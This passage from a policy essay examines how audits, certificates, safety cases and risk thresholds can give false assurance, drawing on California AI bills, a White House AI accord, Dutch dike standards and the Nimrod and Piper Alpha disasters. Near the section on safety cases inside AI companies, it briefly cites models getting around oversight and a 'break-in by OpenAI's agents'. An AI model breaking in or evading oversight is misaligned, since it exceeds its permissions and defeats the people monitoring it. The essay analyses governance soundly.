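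The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, still objected. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent two weeks before the signing, it said the bill didn't explain who identifies a standard or how. It expected companies to buy audits defensively, in case a court held the lack of one against them. The enacted text partly addresses this by not making a developer liable solely for failing to meet a standard, but it doesn't stop a jury from considering that a developer had no audit.

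The Business Software Alliance also warned that a state designation "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", even if the auditors' methods and experience vary widely. The group's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in avoiding audits, but the history of levee accreditation suggests the concern is reasonable.

AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work or audit a company that employed them in a responsible role on the same subject during the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job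 only while they are working on the audit.

The most useful rule for preventing false assurance requires auditors to describe the limits of their work in the report, including anything within its scope that they didn't assess and any important evidence or access they lacked. Rae and Alexander's four cases suggest this could be valuable, because doubts often got lost as findings passed between organisations. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a customer may learn that an audit took place without seeing its limitations.

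Both acts require disclaimers. Under SB 813, the agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria doesn't endorse any AI model. Under AB 1405, it must publish a similar statement about the auditors it registers. Auditors must also clearly display their state registration numbers in all advertising. The number helps customers look up an auditor, but they will see it far more often than the disclaimer, much as homeowners saw the flood map but not the engineer's statement that nobody had guaranteed the levee.

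### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

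The accord contains no numeric threshold, so complying largely means having the right processes. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six auditors could therefore use six different methods and all report that the controls "are operating as intended", the accord's phrase for what they should assess. Outside auditors could still catch serious failures, particularly if they have good access and the board committee acts on what they find. But a company whose controls are too weak could pass if they work as designed.

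The timetable adds to this concern because some auditors may start work before the company has settled the standards they are supposed to check. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord.

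Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a post the day after the signing that the accord "should give people more confidence" that the companies' technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). At that point the companies had only promised to carry out the audits. The promise was no evidence about the models already in use, though it may be a reason to expect safer ones in future.

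The accord may still matter in court. If the largest developers all hire outside auditors, an injured person could argue that a developer without one fell short of industry custom. A signatory could cite its audits as evidence of care, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could find that the whole industry had done too little.

This could change if Congress turned the accord into law, which its signatories accept "may make sense" as the technology develops. A federal law could only make the audits compulsory, or it could also bar state lawsuits against companies that pass them. Barring those lawsuits would give AI developers protection like Medtronic's without any government agency reviewing the product, let alone for 1,200 hours.

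## Alternatives to a fixed number

Dropping the number is not enough. The White House accord has no numeric threshold, yet a company with weak controls could still pass its audits. An alternative helps only if passing is better evidence of safety, meaning that unsafe things pass less often relative to safe ones. Otherwise, people will be just as overconfident in an argument or an estimate as they were in a number.

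### Dutch flood standards

Dikes, dunes and storm barriers protect more than half of the Netherlands from the sea, large lakes and rivers. Until 2017, engineers checked whether these defences could withstand a specified extreme water level, much as American engineers check levees against the 1 percent flood. The law now sets a maximum yearly probability of flooding for most dike segments.

The standards start from a tolerable risk to one person. The Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk* puts this at a 1 in 100,000 chance of drowning in any year, for anyone living behind the dikes. A handbook by ENW, the Dutch network of flood-protection experts, explains how to turn that into a requirement for a dike:

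maximum probability of flooding = (1 / 100,000) / (chance of dying in the flood × share of people not evacuated)

The answer varies greatly with the polder, the low land that a dike encloses:

| Area | Chance of dying in a flood | Maximum if nobody leaves in time | Maximum if 90% leave in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, deep polder | 10% | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large, deep polder | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
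| Shallow polder | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

Economists then work out how much reinforcement would minimise the total cost of building work and expected flood losses, counting €6.7 million for each death. The standard is based on either this result or the limit on individual risk, whichever is stricter. The individual limit is stricter for about a third of segments. In six places where a flood could kill a great many people at once, the standard also takes that danger into account.

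A pass under this system is more informative than a pass on water level alone. A dike that is high enough but has weak foundations, like some of the New Orleans floodwalls, should fail the assessment. The new numbers are hard to compare with the old ones. In part of South Holland, the old standard was a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, while the new limits on the yearly chance of flooding range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. ENW thinks the new requirements are stricter in practice almost everywhere, even though some of the limits look weaker.

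The method also moves some of the uncertainty from the dike to the evacuation plan. Suppose a dike around a large, deep polder just meets a standard of 1 in 100, set on the assumption that 90 percent of people will leave in time. If nobody leaves, the risk to each person is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit, even though the dike complies. ENW tries to guard against this by always including a surprise flood among the scenarios used to produce the evacuation figures.

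### What the first Dutch assessment found

*Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023), a report by the government inspectorate ILT, gives the results of the first assessment. Of 237 segments, 38 percent met the new standards and 62 percent did not, including 26 percent that missed them by a wide margin. Most of the dikes that fell short were not about to break. The standards allow for the population, economy and climate expected in 2050, which is also the deadline for meeting them. A whole segment also fails if it has one weak point.

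Some of the failures may also be false alarms. The software could not yet calculate precise flood probabilities, so engineers sorted the segments into five categories by their rough distance from the standard. In 2020 ENW had warned that some estimates were many times higher than the dike managers' experience suggested. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023), a letter to parliament, attributed the discrepancy partly to limited models and conservative assumptions.

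Failing a sound dike is less dangerous than passing a weak one, but it can divert money from dikes that need it. The same letter estimated that reinforcement until 2050 would cost about €24 billion, with a wide margin of error, against €12.6 billion in planned contributions. When the government later used a quicker method to re-estimate which dikes needed work, ENW (2025) accepted it as a supplement but advised that it could never replace the full assessment.

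In the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), the minister proposed relaxing the standards for 11 segments, mostly on the Wadden Islands off the north coast. On one island, Schiermonnikoog, the limit would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, and most of a planned reinforcement would become unnecessary. The minister's reasons were that the original assumptions about evacuation had been too pessimistic and that engineers now have better flood simulations.

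According to the minister, the islanders' risk of death stays within the national limit. But the permitted chance of at least one flood in 30 years rises from 3 to 26 percent, which matters to homeowners there. Regional politicians wanted a separate standard for the islands. The minister refused, arguing that needlessly strict standards would take money from dikes that urgently need work.

Even a perfect assessment of these dikes would miss part of the flood risk. Klimaatadaptatie Nederland expects the largest risks to shift from the central river area to cities such as Amsterdam and Gouda, and to land that smaller, regional waterways could flood.

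### Pricing flood insurance without a line

FEMA kept its levee standard but changed how it prices flood insurance. Premiums used to depend mainly on the flood zone and the building's height relative to the 1 percent flood. Under Risk Rating 2.0, introduced for new policies in October 2021 and for renewals in April 2022, they depend on each building's distance from water, elevation, rebuilding cost and exposure to several kinds of flood. Owners of similar houses on either side of a flood zone boundary may now pay almost the same, and a levee that FEMA has not accredited can still lower the premium.

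A homeowner learns more from a price that rises gradually with the risk than from a yes or a no. However, the old line still determines who must buy insurance and which building rules apply, so a family just outside it may never ask for a quote. Federal law also limits most increases to 18 percent a year. The US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2023 that the median premium would have to rise from $689 to $1,288 to match the risk. About 9 percent of policyholders would eventually need increases of more than 300 percent, so their premiums will understate their risk for at least nine years.

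Most complaints have been about cost and secrecy. Ten states led by Louisiana sued in 2023, arguing among other things that FEMA had not properly explained its method. Few people can check a catastrophe model, so its results are harder to verify than which side of a line a house is on. More accurate prices can also leave people less protected if those at highest risk can't afford them and drop their insurance.

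### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

A safety case makes the operator responsible for the reasoning about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas in 1992 because of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a written permit system meant to prevent this mistake, and a government inspector had visited a few weeks earlier without finding the problem. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. It recommended that operators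 identify the major hazards of each installation and show the regulator how they controlled them.

A safety case can make approval more informative because it has to cover hazards that no general rule mentions. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, and has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But operators also improved shut-off valves and emergency shelters in those years, and a different regulator took over, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from safety cases.

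Britain's Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case too. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had finished the safety case only the year before, another company had advised on it as an independent check, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

The Nimrod Review (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had become a paper exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years, and the independent adviser approved work it had not properly checked.

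The false assurance here came from an argument, not a badly chosen number. Engineers had written the argument for this particular aircraft, and it was supposed to cover every serious hazard. Strong prior belief and distance from the analysis, two of Rae and Alexander's conditions for probative blindness, had the same effect on an argument as on a test result. An argument also has a weakness of its own, because people whose task is to show that something is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is. It does set out assumptions that a critic can attack, but this helps only if a competent critic reads it. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written by people who knew the aircraft.

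### Risk thresholds for AI

A risk threshold for AI would directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it could require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using such limits mostly to help set capability thresholds, on which companies would mainly base their decisions. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.

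The Dutch take similar steps to turn a risk of drowning into a limit for a dike, but they have records of flood deaths. AI developers have no comparable record for biological attacks, which is also why the harmonised expected-harm floor could not cover biology. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also warn that a strict limit would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

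Koessler and colleagues' proposal can make a capability finding more informative, because outsiders could see how much harm the threshold is supposed to prevent. It also leaves more to judgement, so a company could cite "other considerations" to excuse a threshold that looks too lax by its own estimates. Koessler and colleagues see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

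### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would give numbers a larger role. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions that the certificate covers, such as how much glare can hit a car's camera. The developer would then test the system within that range:

1. Take an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies at random.
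2. Record how confident the system is in its favourite wrong answer for each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, rescaling them if necessary.
4. Use that distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer would win, including failures too rare to appear in the sample.
5. Repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the estimate plus the margin is no higher than the official failure rate. This would give buyers and independent testers far more than most certificates do. Buyers would know which failure rate the certificate covers and under what conditions, and testers could repeat the test without seeing inside the model.

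The estimate depends on the scores following a normal distribution, and language models' scores often don't. When researchers randomly changed single letters in sentences, the scores frequently failed the check for normality, even after rescaling. The method still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true success rate of about 94 percent. But this error is 1.7 million times the failure rate in Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic braking system that is allowed to fail once in a billion hours.

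The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the data. To get the margin down to t with a chance α of being wrong, the number of independent samples has to be

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

For a margin of one in a billion and 99 percent confidence, the test needs about 2.3 × 10^18 altered images. A computer testing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. The target is also a rate per hour of driving, while the test measures a rate per altered image, so someone would have to convert one into the other. Levy and Perl presented the braking system as a proof of concept and did not certify a real one. The method looks more practical for much higher failure rates.

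Levy and Perl accept that the certified rate no longer applies once real conditions move materially outside the tested range, even if the test was sound. For a car, they suggest a monitor that detects such conditions and starts a low-risk manoeuvre. An equivalent for a chatbot is harder to imagine, because people keep finding new uses for chatbots. The certification method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

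If the scores fail the normality check, the developer may narrow the certified conditions until the scores pass, provided that the certificate lists the excluded conditions. This is legitimate, but a buyer may notice only that the system is certified.

### Safety cases and evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training. The same month, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do.

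Requiring a safety case before training would address a gap in the present policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released, but its coverage of models used only internally is limited to some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. The break-in by OpenAI's agents, for example, came before any release decision. A safety case for training would have to explain what keeps a model contained, who watches it and when they would stop the training.

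However, nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the argument would have to rely on predictions from earlier models. Those predictions may be wrong about abilities that appear for the first time. The company would also be arguing for its own project, often after committing a lot of money to it. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong even though it could draw on decades of flying experience.

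An outside evaluator working inside the company might notice such problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These commitments are firmer than those in the three policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which all expressed only an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

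An evaluator who visits for a few days sees the results the company chooses to show. One who is there throughout could also learn which tests staff abandoned or repeated until the model passed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them to another site after a few years so that they don't become too close to the staff. But those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers. If the company pays the evaluator and can block the findings, the evaluator would know more than an outsider, but the public might not learn any of it.

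### Smaller repairs

A regulator can also keep a fixed number, with the predictability and equal treatment that it brings, and repair some of its weaknesses.

**Several tiers** restore some of the information that a single pass mark removes. British nuclear regulation, as Koessler and colleagues note, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the Dutch assessment, 10 percent of segments met the legal minimum but had crossed an earlier warning level, which gave their managers time to plan repairs. However, tiers create more boundaries to argue over, and they don't fix a poor proxy. Five grades of Class 0 would still have left out the core of the panel.

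**Expiry dates** limit how long people can rely on an old result. Dutch dike managers must reassess every segment at least once every 12 years. This is expensive across 3,500 kilometres of defences, and the interval would be far too long for AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. This is weaker than an expiry date because the old report stands if the company decides that nothing important has changed. Hutt Hospital's ten-year-old rating shows why a date matters, but a firm deadline can also force a hospital or town to act before anyone has had time to reassess the risk.

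**Duties to report dangers even when a limit is met** give regulators evidence that the compliance test missed. American car makers must tell the government about safety defects even in cars that meet every federal standard, and most recalls are for such defects rather than for violations of a standard. The weakness of these duties is that they rely on companies to report their own defects. Some General Motors staff knew about a faulty ignition switch for about a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014, and the fault caused at least 124 deaths. Reporting also takes staff time, and a regulator that receives too many trivial reports may overlook the serious ones.

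**Publishing the residual risk** tells people how much risk remains after a standard is met. The Dutch publish the category and calculated flood probability of each dike segment online, according to ENW. But dike managers had trouble interpreting the results, and several accepted a segment's category while doubting its probability. Residents would presumably find the results even harder to interpret. Publishing a figure that has already been calculated costs little, but a bad estimate can frighten people needlessly or reassure them with false precision.

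**Separating the tester from the tested** has the best evidence. In Gujarat, India, factories ordinarily chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random half of the factories in the study, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

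The Dutch use a milder version in which managers assess their own dikes and the inspectorate (ILT) reviews the reports. ILT raised points on 67 percent of the drafts, from small flaws to breaches of the rules. Many managers then corrected their reports, but the overall verdict on a dike segment rarely changed. ILT checked every report for completeness and plausibility but only a sample for correctness, so it may have missed some errors. Full independence would cost more, and for AI it would require outsiders who have scarce skills and are given access to valuable secrets.
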